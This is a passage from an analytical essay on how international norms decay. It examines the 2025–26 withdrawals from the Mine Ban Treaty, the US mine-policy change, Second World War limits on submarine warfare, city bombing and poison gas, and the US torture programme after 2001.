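On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would follow. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson writes that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

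The decisions did not simply follow military advice. In December 2024, three months before the joint statement, the commander of Estonia's defence forces told a parliamentary committee that an assessment had found no current need to leave. Latvia's forces had reached the same conclusion in January 2024. Finland carried out a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it. When the prime minister announced the decision, he said Finland faced no immediate military threat.

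A few months of fighting in Ukraine are unlikely to have overturned all these assessments. The officers had said that they could defend the country without the mines, but the ministers were probably considering whether it made sense to rule out any weapon when Russia had ruled out none. They may also have wanted to show Moscow and their own voters that they were serious. Because a member that is already at war cannot leave the treaty, a government that thought it might want the mines in five years also had to withdraw while it was still at peace.

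Mines are also cheap. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland plans to buy one million antipersonnel mines for €100 million, or about €100 each. Lithuania and Poland also intend to start production. A government need not think a weapon will be decisive to buy it at that price. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase endangers civilians and weakens their protection under humanitarian law.

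Other members responded mildly. At least 22 expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross, but the final report of the December 2025 meeting went no further than "regret" and "setback". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Some delegations said they understood the departing countries' security concerns. Weak condemnation can mean that a norm is eroding, but here it may be because many members are allies of the five countries or sympathise with their fear of Russia. A future violator will still notice that the five faced very few consequences for leaving.

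All five countries that left the treaty border Russia. Norway also borders Russia but has remained, so sharing a border with Russia was not enough on its own to make a country leave.

### The Hegseth memo and the mines near Shiraz

On 2 December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo rescinding Biden's policy. The memo, which the Washington Post reported later that month, removed the geographic limits and let regional commanders decide where and when to use non-persistent antipersonnel mines. Officials said the change would allow case-by-case decisions that took account of civilian harm.

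Less than four months later, during the war with Iran, photographs on social media showed can-shaped devices lying in a village on the southern edge of Shiraz. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that three independent weapons experts consulted by the research group Bellingcat thought they were BLU-91/B mines. Aircraft scatter these from an American system called Gator, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have it. US Central Command declined to comment. Iranian state media said the devices had killed people, though accounts of the number differ.

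The BLU-91/B is an anti-tank mine that explodes when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, so the Mine Ban Treaty would not forbid it even if the United States were a member. It was probably meant to block mobile missile launchers, since several Iranian missile sites lie about five kilometres away. It still endangers civilians. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that other vehicles could set it off and that it may self-destruct without warning hours or days after landing.

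However, Gator can also carry antipersonnel mines, and is one of the mixed systems that American negotiators tried to exempt in 1997. The pictures from Shiraz show no antipersonnel mines, but a few photographs from one area cannot prove that none fell elsewhere. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), whether American forces had used both kinds of mine and what the current policy was.

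On the evidence so far, the last known American use of antipersonnel mines is still the one in 2002. If the aircraft carried only anti-tank mines, planners may have left out antipersonnel mines because of the stigma, or they may just have wanted to stop vehicles. The attack does weaken the American record on anti-tank mines, which the United States had not used on any real scale since 1991 and has now apparently dropped close to people's homes.

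### What the casualty figures measure

The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on 24 November, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that this was the highest annual total since 2020. About 84 percent of the victims were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

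As Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) explains, these figures cover landmines of all types and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and pieces of cluster bombs, so they do not measure violations of the ban. Many victims also come across weapons that soldiers left behind years ago. Syria's total rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar, where both sides are still laying mines, had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country.

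The 2024 breakdown by mine type is more useful for judging the norm. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties that year, about a quarter of the total. That was three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Victim-activated improvised mines, which armed groups typically make, caused another 2,077. The increase in casualties from factory-made mines is consistent with governments using them more, although some of those mines will be old.

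### How far the norm has bent

For Russia and Myanmar, laying antipersonnel mines is ordinary policy. If the norm is supposed to cover every state, it has collapsed for at least one major power, though Russia never followed it consistently. More surprisingly, five governments that used to support the norm have left the treaty. All five had voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines, but when their leaders came to see the mines as worth having, the stigma did not stop them from giving up the ban within months.

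This supports the sceptics' view that much of the earlier restraint required little sacrifice, but it does not show that the norm had no effect. The five governments announced their plans to leave the treaty, went through their parliaments and waited out the notice period, and there is no evidence that any of them has laid mines since. The United States has gone further in its stated policy but is not known to have acted on it.

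The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, including Ukraine, whose suspension the other members do not recognise. In the latest period it lost five members and gained Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which would be slow and expensive to replace. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025.

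Governments also still try to avoid blame for using mines. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of laying new ones along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had lost a foot or a leg. Thailand used the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation and briefed 40 diplomats from member states. Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British expert who examined pictures of them thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia may well have been lying, but a government that lies about its mines expects consequences for using them.

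Finland expects to sign contracts for its new mines by late 2027, and production should begin in 2028. Until then, a Finnish government could rejoin the treaty without destroying or digging up any new mines.

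## Submarines, city bombing and poison gas in the Second World War

The norms on nuclear use, nuclear testing and landmines came under pressure from different governments in different decades, so it is hard to tell which of their features mattered. The Second World War allows a closer comparison, because the same governments entered it with three limits on how they would fight. A treaty rule required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, a looser understanding protected civilians from air attack, and another treaty banned the use of poison gas. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed. The limit on gas mostly held, although Italy had broken it in Ethiopia before the war and Japan broke it in China.

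### The submarine rule and its breakdown in the Atlantic

Under the older "cruiser rules", a warship could stop a merchant ship, search it for war supplies, and capture or sink it once the crew was safe. Submarines struggled to do this because they had few men to spare for boarding, little room for prisoners, and hulls that made them easy to destroy on the surface. In the First World War Germany gave up trying and sank merchant ships without warning. This practice, known as unrestricted submarine warfare, helped bring the United States into the war in 1917.

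The naval powers kept the old rules afterwards and wrote them into Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. When most of that treaty was about to expire, they confirmed the article in a protocol of 6 November 1936. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers "in a place of safety". Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was close. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. By 1939 all the main naval powers, including Germany and Japan, had accepted the rule.

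Germany began the war with orders to obey the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. On 3 September 1939 a U-boat nevertheless sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. Germany denied responsibility. It then loosened its orders in steps, which the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg set out in its judgment on Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boats. At first, U-boats could attack ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios. On 21 September they were ordered to attack any ship, neutral or not, that sailed without lights in the English Channel at night. On 17 October Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.

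In January 1940 Germany extended the orders to neutral ships in parts of the North Sea and the Bristol Channel, and then in waters near the enemy coast where it could pretend that a mine had done the damage. The last of these orders exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. German leaders evidently still expected open violations to harm them diplomatically, but they responded by disguising some attacks and sparing the countries that mattered most to them.

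British policy made the rule harder to follow. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. A U-boat that surfaced to give a warning might therefore be shelled, rammed or reported to aircraft. Germany could argue that such ships had become part of the British navy, and Britain could answer that it had armed them because of what Germany did in the First World War. The protocol did not define a merchant ship or specify whether one could carry a gun, so it could not settle the argument.

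### The American order of 7 December 1941

Admiral Harold Stark, the US chief of naval operations, acted without any such sequence of provocations. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Japan had attacked without declaring war, but it had not yet begun sinking American merchant ships in the way the order allowed the navy to sink Japanese ones.

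The navy had prepared the decision for a year. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009), a history of the order by an American submarine officer, traces the decision to Stark and his chief war planner, Richmond Kelly Turner. HistoryNet's review of the book summarises the steps. A war plan of December 1940 let fleet commanders close certain areas to merchant shipping. In February 1941 Stark told the commander in Asia that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant ships in those areas. By September Stark and Turner had resolved to begin unrestricted warfare as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call it retaliation.

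Holwitt found no document showing that they had discussed this with President Franklin Roosevelt or the navy secretary. The reviewer doubts that Roosevelt knew nothing, because he followed naval affairs closely and liked to be able to deny things. According to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, the navy's lawyers recognised that unrestricted warfare would violate the 1936 protocol and drafted justifications, including necessity and reprisal.

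The crews were less prepared. Dick Voge, who commanded a submarine at the start of the war, recalled that they had been ready for "an orthodox, an ethical war". The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authority to wage unrestricted warfare. In April 1944, after more than two years of such warfare, the navy reissued its legal instructions and still told its officers that Article 22 bound them.

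The American submarine force, with about 1.6 percent of the navy's personnel, sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships totalling about 4.8 million tons. Japan had started the war with 6.3 million tons and built more during it. By early 1945 almost no oil from South-East Asia was reaching Japan, and many Japanese soldiers and civilians were starving.

The navy never replaced the limit it had dropped. After sinking three fishing boats in three days and leaving no survivors, Lieutenant Commander Slade Cutter asked his admiral whether he had to keep sinking them. The admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide, and Cutter stopped. Another commander, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on survivors of a troopship and their lifeboats in January 1943, reasoning that any soldier who reached shore could kill Americans. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt counts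 195 Indians and 87 Japanese dead from all causes, including the sinking. The navy did not punish Morton, but few other commanders followed his example.

### Dönitz at Nuremberg

The Nuremberg judges had to decide whether Germany's submarine war was a crime when the victors had fought in the same way. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), Dönitz's lawyer pointed out that the 1930 treaty had dropped the criminal penalties in a 1922 draft treaty. The tribunal still applied the treaty's rule, but how it did so depended on who the victims were.

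The Nuremberg tribunal refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships. It held that sinking neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared violated the 1936 London Protocol, which made no exception for such zones although governments had known about them from the previous war. It found that his orders not to rescue survivors were also a violation. The defence had argued that enemy aircraft made rescue suicidal. The judges replied that this might be true, but that "the Protocol is explicit" and a commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship go. They did not find enough evidence that he had ordered the killing of survivors.

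The International Military Tribunal found these violations but declined to punish Dönitz for them. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and a written statement by Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. It sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison for other crimes. The judgment thus preserved the rule as law, but it also showed future commanders that they might go unpunished for breaking it if their enemies had broken it too.

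### From restraint to area bombing

Rules for air attack never became a binding treaty. Between December 1922 and February 1923, a commission of jurists from six countries met at The Hague and drafted a code of air warfare. Article 24 allowed bombing only against a "military objective", a target whose destruction would bring a distinct military advantage. Aircraft had to spare such a target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) called the draft the best thought so far on the subject, but noted that it did not define aerial bombardment. In April 1930, a British minister told the House of Commons that the powers had been unable to agree on the rules and that Britain had therefore taken no steps to ratify them (Hansard, 1930).

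In a telegram on the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise publicly that they would "under no circumstances" bomb civilians or undefended cities, provided their opponents kept to the same rule. France replied the same day, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Paris, William Bullitt. Two days later, in a joint declaration circulated by the British Foreign Office, Britain and France welcomed the appeal and promised to spare civilians.

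Hitler also told the Reichstag on 1 September that he had limited his air force to military objectives, and threatened a crushing reply if the enemy did not do the same. German aircraft had already begun to attack Warsaw. They bombed the city six times that day, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1943). By mid-September his headquarters had announced that German forces would bomb open towns in Poland, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) reported.

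In western Europe, both sides held back from bombing cities until May 1940 because neither had much to gain by starting. British and French leaders believed the German air force was stronger than theirs and wanted time to build more aircraft, while Hitler hoped they would make peace. The restraint ended through a series of decisions and mistakes, many of which looked like policy to the other side. On 10 May German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, and Berlin blamed the Allies. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the Dutch were negotiating the city's surrender, after an order to turn back failed to reach all of them. The next day the British cabinet authorised attacks on oil plants and railways in Germany, partly because the front in France was breaking.

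On the night of 24 August some German crews dropped bombs on London, probably after losing their way. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night. Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities, and on 7 September his air force began the bombing of London that the British called the Blitz.

British policy changed further because bomber crews could not hit smaller targets. They flew at night to survive, and in August 1941 an official study of their photographs found that only about a third of those who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The government chose a target that crews could find rather than accept that most such raids were pointless. In February 1942 it directed Bomber Command to aim at civilian morale, especially that of industrial workers. Bomber Command's raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, and by then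 deliberately bombing residential districts was ordinary policy. In Europe the United States preferred to aim at factories, often through cloud and with poor accuracy, but in 1945 it burned Japanese cities.

No single order marks the collapse of restraint on city bombing as clearly as Stark's order does for submarines. Each government could describe its latest step as retaliation or as an attack on a military target in a city, and nobody had the authority under the unratified 1923 air warfare rules to contradict it.

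### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and several powers reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons. Germany and Italy had ratified the protocol before the war, while the United States and Japan had only signed it.

Italy used gas first, during its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on soldiers and villages. Italian officials defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it did not add an oil embargo, and Italy won. Japan used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas for years in China, which, like Ethiopia, could not retaliate with gas.

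Armies prepared for gas warfare on a huge scale but did not use gas against enemies that could retaliate. Britain, Germany and the United States each produced at least tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents. Germany's stocks included about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies did not know about and could not easily have protected their troops against. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship secretly loaded with mustard gas bombs, which the United States had sent to the front in case Germany used gas first. Gas from the wreck killed dozens of people. Someone could easily have reported this as a chemical attack, but an army doctor traced the injuries to the Allied cargo.

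On several occasions, leaders considered using gas first. In 1940 Churchill was prepared to spray it on any German force that landed in Britain, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. At the same time, his staff were planning to use it only in reply. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records their request for a scheme of "instant retaliation" if Germany used gas on Britain.

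In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on German cities. He told them it was absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the last war. People had thought the bombing of open cities forbidden in that war, he added, and now everyone did it as a matter of course, a change he compared to fashions in women's skirts. The chiefs advised against gas on military grounds. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, quotes his grudging reply that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Lewis concludes that military opposition and the fear of retaliation, rather than the taboo, kept gas off the battlefield. Churchill's reply gives some support to that view, but he did list the parsons as an obstacle, though he might have overruled them if the generals had been on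 his side.

American officers also discussed using gas late in the war. In May 1945 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the idea of using it against Japanese troops who held out in caves and bunkers. He thought it no less humane than the flamethrowers American soldiers were already using. Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, but he had died by then, and Japan surrendered before his successor had to decide.

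The norm applied only to gas as a weapon of war. Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate and had no government to threaten retaliation on their behalf.

### Legro's comparison

In *Which Norms Matter* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro used these three cases to test whether stronger norms produce more restraint. He measured a norm's strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the rules define what is allowed and how well people understand them. Durability is how long the rules have existed and how well they have survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept them in treaties and diplomacy. Legro assessed each norm as it stood before the war, so he could not call a norm strong simply because states later obeyed it.

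| Limit | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Conduct in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Clear duty to secure the crew before sinking a ship | Germany broke the old rules in 1914–18; governments restored them in 1930 and 1936 | All main naval powers accepted the rule | Germany abandoned it within months and the United States on its first day |
| Gas | Clear ban on use, with no limit on stocks | Armies broke earlier bans in 1914–18; Italy broke the protocol in 1935–36 | Most powers ratified; the United States and Japan did not | Armies that could retaliate against each other did not use it in battle |
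| City bombing | Disagreement over what counts as a military objective | No binding rule survived from before the war | Governments could not agree on the 1923 draft | Restraint in the west until May 1940, then area bombing |

On these measures the submarine norm was the strongest, followed by the gas norm and then the bombing norm. But a norm's strength did not predict whether governments would follow it. The limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships collapsed about as fast as any, while the norm against using gas lasted.

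Legro found that the organisational culture of the armed services, meaning the beliefs each service shared about how to win wars, was a better guide. Such beliefs affect what a service buys and practises, how it interprets its enemy's behaviour and what it advises its government to do. Dönitz had built the German submarine arm to attack trade. Britain's navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and was slower to abandon the rules, although it also had fewer enemy merchant ships to attack. British airmen had argued since the 1920s that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force had mostly prepared to support ground troops. Gas had no comparable supporters. Army officers in most countries saw it as an awkward weapon that slowed their own advance, and chemical warfare specialists had little influence on war plans.

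This explains why Britain developed area bombing further than Germany did, even though British leaders feared in 1939 that Germany would win an exchange of raids on cities. Bomber Command had the aircraft for area bombing, commanders who favoured it and a theory of how it would win the war. After the defeat of France, the command was also almost the only means Britain had of attacking Germany.

The American submarine campaign fits Legro's explanation less well. The submarine force had trained for an entirely different war, yet its leaders abandoned the rule on the first day. The force's old habits affected its results more than they affected that decision. American submarines sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, because of faulty torpedoes, cautious commanders and unrealistic tactics. In 1944 they sank 603. A small group of senior officers can evidently overrule a service's habits when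 they expect to gain enough.

It is also hard to say where a military culture comes from. Germany prepared for submarine attacks on trade partly because Britain depended on imports and had a much larger surface fleet, so strategic advantage may explain both the culture and the conduct. Similarly, the stigma on gas after the First World War may have kept money and ambitious officers away from it. In that case, the norm helped produce the military indifference that Legro treats as the better explanation, much as the Mine Ban Treaty led Finland's army to plan without mines.

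### Retaliation and the usefulness of gas

Deterrence is the main rival explanation for the gas case, and there is good evidence for it. In May 1942 Churchill threatened to drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and the Allies later had the bombers to do so. In 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist who worked on the German programme, about the enemy's gas. Ambros said the Allies could make more mustard gas than Germany and probably knew about tabun. He was wrong about tabun, but Germany did not use the agent. Japan hardly ever used gas on American or British troops, who could have retaliated with gas.

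Deterrence alone does not explain why restraint held for gas but not for city bombing. Britain and Germany could both retaliate against a raid on a city, and each feared the other's response, but their restraint lasted only eight months. It probably failed partly because bombing could escalate by degrees. A stray bomb on a suburb might be an accident, and a raid on a railway yard would also hit the houses around it, so neither side knew exactly when the limit had been crossed. Gas offered fewer intermediate steps, which is Schelling's argument for "no gas" as a limit. Air forces were also already flying over enemy territory every night with ordinary bombs, so they only had to change targets to attack cities.

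Fear of retaliation is also a poor explanation for American restraint in the Pacific. By 1945 Japan had almost no means of attacking American cities with gas, and American marines were suffering heavy losses against troops in caves, where gas would have been effective. Roosevelt's policy and the low priority the services had given to gas probably mattered more.

Others overstate the case when they argue that gas was simply not worth using. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), a quarter of the artillery shells that both sides fired by the end of the First World War contained chemicals, and commanders would hardly have fired so many if they had thought them useless. But gas was less attractive to an army advancing quickly. The German army of 1940 and 1941 wanted to move through the ground it attacked, and it depended on large numbers of horses, which are difficult to protect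 from gas.

By June 1944 Germany was on the defensive, and gas would have been much more useful to it. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops landing in Normandy, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of lasting gas on Omaha Beach could have cost them their foothold. Low military value therefore cannot fully explain why Germany held back that day, and fear of what Allied bombers would drop on German cities is a better explanation. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other, with military distaste for gas keeping proposals for first use rare and easy to reject.

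### What clarity could not do for the submarine rule

The submarine rule had the qualities lawyers usually want in a limit on weapons. It set out exactly what a commander had to do, nearly every naval power had accepted it, and survivors could usually publicly report violations. Germany's attempt to blame mines suggests that these qualities had some effect at first. But a clear rule mainly helps others recognise a violation. It does not make the violation less useful, or make a government or its navy willing to accept the disadvantages of obeying it.

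Restraint put submarines at an unusually large disadvantage. An army without gas could still fight with shells and machine guns, but a submarine that surfaced and gave a warning lost its main advantage over the ships it hunted. In 1935 the American officer Hyman Rickover predicted that navies would ignore the treaty because it gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones, according to HistoryNet. The threat of retaliation was also a weak deterrent. Germany depended much less on overseas trade than Britain, and Japan did not seriously threaten American shipping, so the countries that gained most from unrestricted warfare had less to fear from the same treatment.

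A looser rule that allowed attacks on armed ships and convoys might have lasted longer in the Atlantic. German commanders could have obeyed it in the autumn of 1939 at less risk to themselves, and neutral ships might have kept some protection for longer. Such a rule would not have restrained the United States, which wanted to sink every ship that carried Japan's trade, armed or not.

Lawyers eventually adopted much of that looser version. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of war at sea that legal and naval experts published in 1994, allows attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that sail in convoy or carry more than light arms. It still requires submarines to stop and search other merchant ships, on the basis of the 1936 protocol. That protocol remains in force with 53 parties, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, an entry in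 the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. Holwitt doubts that the commander of a nuclear submarine would give up stealth to obey it, and Nimitz said at the time of the Nuremberg trials that the United States would probably wage unrestricted submarine warfare again.

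## Torture: the United States after September 2001

The ban on torture had stronger legal backing in 2001 than the submarine rule had in 1939, and the United States had helped to write it. After al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the American government nevertheless authorised its officers to slam prisoners against walls, keep them awake for days and bring them close to drowning. The government ended these practices some years later and has since restored much of the ban, but it never prosecuted the people who designed the programme.

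### A ban without exceptions

The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that an official deliberately inflicts, or lets others inflict, for purposes such as punishment, intimidation or obtaining information. Under the convention, no emergency can justify torture, not even war. The convention also requires governments to prevent cruel treatment that falls short of torture, but it does not expressly rule out exceptions to that duty.

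The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994, and Congress made torture abroad a felony. In 1999 the government told the UN that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture". More than 120 countries had ratified the convention by 2000, according to *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019), a study of how American conduct affected the norm against torture.

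Many governments that had joined the convention still tortured prisoners. The United States had attached conditions when it ratified the convention, one of which limited mental torture to "prolonged mental harm" from a short list of causes, such as a threat of imminent death. A lawyer could therefore argue that a terrifying method was legal if its effects wore off.

### The legal memos

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions' guarantee of humane treatment did not cover prisoners from al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The New York Review of Books writes that the United States had given its enemies these protections in all previous wars. That may be true of official policy since 1949, but American soldiers waterboarded prisoners in the Philippines around 1900.

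On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other departments treat as binding, sent the White House a memo that narrowed the definition of torture. John Yoo drafted most of it, and his superior, Jay Bybee, signed it. They wrote that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death, and that mental suffering counted only if the harm lasted for months or years. They took the comparison with organ failure from laws on health benefits, which use similar words to describe a medical emergency. A second memo that day approved ten methods for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. One of the methods was waterboarding, in which interrogators strap a man to a tilted board and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning.

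In the first memo, government lawyers also argued that the president's wartime power as commander in chief could override the law against torture. Andrea Birdsall argued in 2016 that the United States had disputed only what the norm meant, not whether it was valid. Schmidt and Sikkink disagree. They call the American position "covert validity contestation", because the government publicly denied that it tortured while its lawyers secretly justified exceptions to a rule that allows none. The argument about presidential power supports Schmidt and Sikkink's view, because it challenged whether the ban could bind the president in wartime, not just what counted as torture.

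After newspapers obtained the first memo in 2004, the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew it. The replacement called torture abhorrent and dropped the comparison with organ failure, but the office stated in a footnote that it would still have approved the methods already in use. In May 2005 the office secretly approved them again, including their use in combination.

### From one prisoner to Abu Ghraib

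The fullest public account of the CIA programme is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). It identifies 119 people whom the CIA held between 2002 and 2009. The agency used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. The CIA wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119, according to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*.

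The interrogations were harsher than the CIA had told the government. Officers kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions. The agency's records describe the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September attacks, as a "series of near drownings". At a prison in Afghanistan code-named Cobalt, guards kept men chained in total darkness with a bucket for a toilet, and one of them died, probably partly because of the cold.

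The CIA has admitted waterboarding three men. Democracy Now!'s *Ex-Contractor's Testimony Suggests CIA Tortured More Prisoners Than It Admitted* (2026) describes government records suggesting that it waterboarded others. A former translator at Cobalt told the FBI in 2012 that he had seen another prisoner lying on a board with his head tilted down into water.

The military soon adopted similar methods. In December 2002 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved isolation, stress positions, nudity and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American base in Cuba. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, after the navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, objected. In April 2003 he issued a narrower list. MERIP's *Torture and the Lawless New Paradigm* (2005), an article from a Middle East research group, notes that civilian officials at the Pentagon relied on the same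 legal opinions as the CIA. Interrogators in Afghanistan and Iraq copied the methods. In April 2004 photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad showed American soldiers abusing naked and hooded Iraqis. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded in 2008 that Rumsfeld's approval had directly caused abuse at Guantánamo and contributed to abuse in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The Justice Department approved an exception for one prisoner whom the CIA thought unusually important. Within two years, soldiers were using some of the same methods on Iraqis who knew little or nothing. Not every soldier at Abu Ghraib was following a policy, and courts-martial later convicted eleven of them.

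### What the interrogations produced

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the methods did not work. Seven of the 39 prisoners gave no intelligence while the CIA held them. Several invented information, and others talked before being subjected to the techniques or without being subjected to them. The committee also examined 20 of the successes the CIA had cited most often to defend the programme. In some, the prisoners' statements had nothing to do with the success. In the rest, the government already had the information from other sources, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

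The CIA disputed the committee's account of 18 of the 20 cases, according to Time. Its director, John Brennan, acknowledged mistakes but said that the interrogations "did produce intelligence that helped thwart attack plans, capture terrorists, and save lives". The committee's Republican members also rejected the findings. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes them endorsing Brennan's earlier complaint that the study was a "prosecutor's brief". The committee's staff had not interviewed CIA officers, largely because a criminal investigation was under way. But they had read six million pages of the agency's documents and used interviews by the agency's inspector general.

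The two sides were partly answering different questions. Brennan said that prisoners who went through the techniques had provided useful intelligence, but that nobody could know whether the techniques were the reason. That leaves the CIA without evidence for the claim it had used to justify the programme, that harsh treatment achieved more than ordinary questioning would have. The committee could not prove what each prisoner would have said under gentler questioning.

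### Why the ban gave way

Officials authorised the methods because they believed lives depended on them. They expected more attacks, and in the weeks after 11 September someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled in her foreword to its study that politicians and the public had urged the CIA to do whatever it could. She also noted that before 2001 the CIA had concluded from its own experience that coercion does not produce intelligence and probably leads to false answers.

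The CIA had no established corps of interrogators to defend that conclusion. It hired two psychologists who had worked on training American airmen to withstand torture, and they adapted the training methods for questioning prisoners. Some of those methods imitated Chinese interrogations in the Korean War, which had produced false confessions. FBI agents, who had questioned Abu Zubaydah first, objected and left. A few senior people overruled the established practices of the organisations beneath them, as had happened with the American submarine order of 1941.

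The wording of the convention made this easier. The ban on torture has no exceptions, but whether an act is torture depends on how severe the pain is, which nobody can measure. The lawyers could raise the threshold for severity and still say the government obeyed the law. They also assessed the methods largely one by one, while interrogators used several at once for days or weeks. Luban and Newell argue that the CIA's conduct was unequivocally torture under American law. They think lawyers and commentators on all sides focused too much on the dozen or so listed techniques and misunderstood the basic character of the interrogations.

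Outsiders could see very little of how the CIA treated its prisoners. The agency held them in other countries, did not admit that it had them and kept the Red Cross away. In 2005 it destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another man. This abuse was harder to detect than the sinking of a merchant ship, which survivors can report and the owner will notice, because a prisoner in a secret cell cannot report a violation to anyone. Most of what the public learned before 2006 came from leaks.

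Fear of reprisal did not protect the prisoners either, because al-Qaeda killed captives however the United States treated its own. In January 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell warned that setting aside the Geneva Conventions would weaken the protection of American troops, but this was mainly a risk in future wars against other enemies. MERIP's *The Afterlives of Torture* (2018) attributes the worldwide rise of torture in the twentieth century partly to wars between states and non-state groups. Governments in such wars have less reason to expect that treating prisoners well will protect their own captured soldiers.

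### Effects in other countries

In his thesis *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) argued that the American norm against torture was dying slowly. He described senior members of the Bush administration as "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary tool until many Americans accepted it. He thought that most of the world still believed in the norm, but that further torture by liberal states might cause a crisis there too. *How Norms Die* judged the American norm probably dead, mainly because polls showed that most Americans would accept torture in some circumstances. Both McKeown and Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) noted that political scientists had written a great deal about how norms spread but very little about how they decay.

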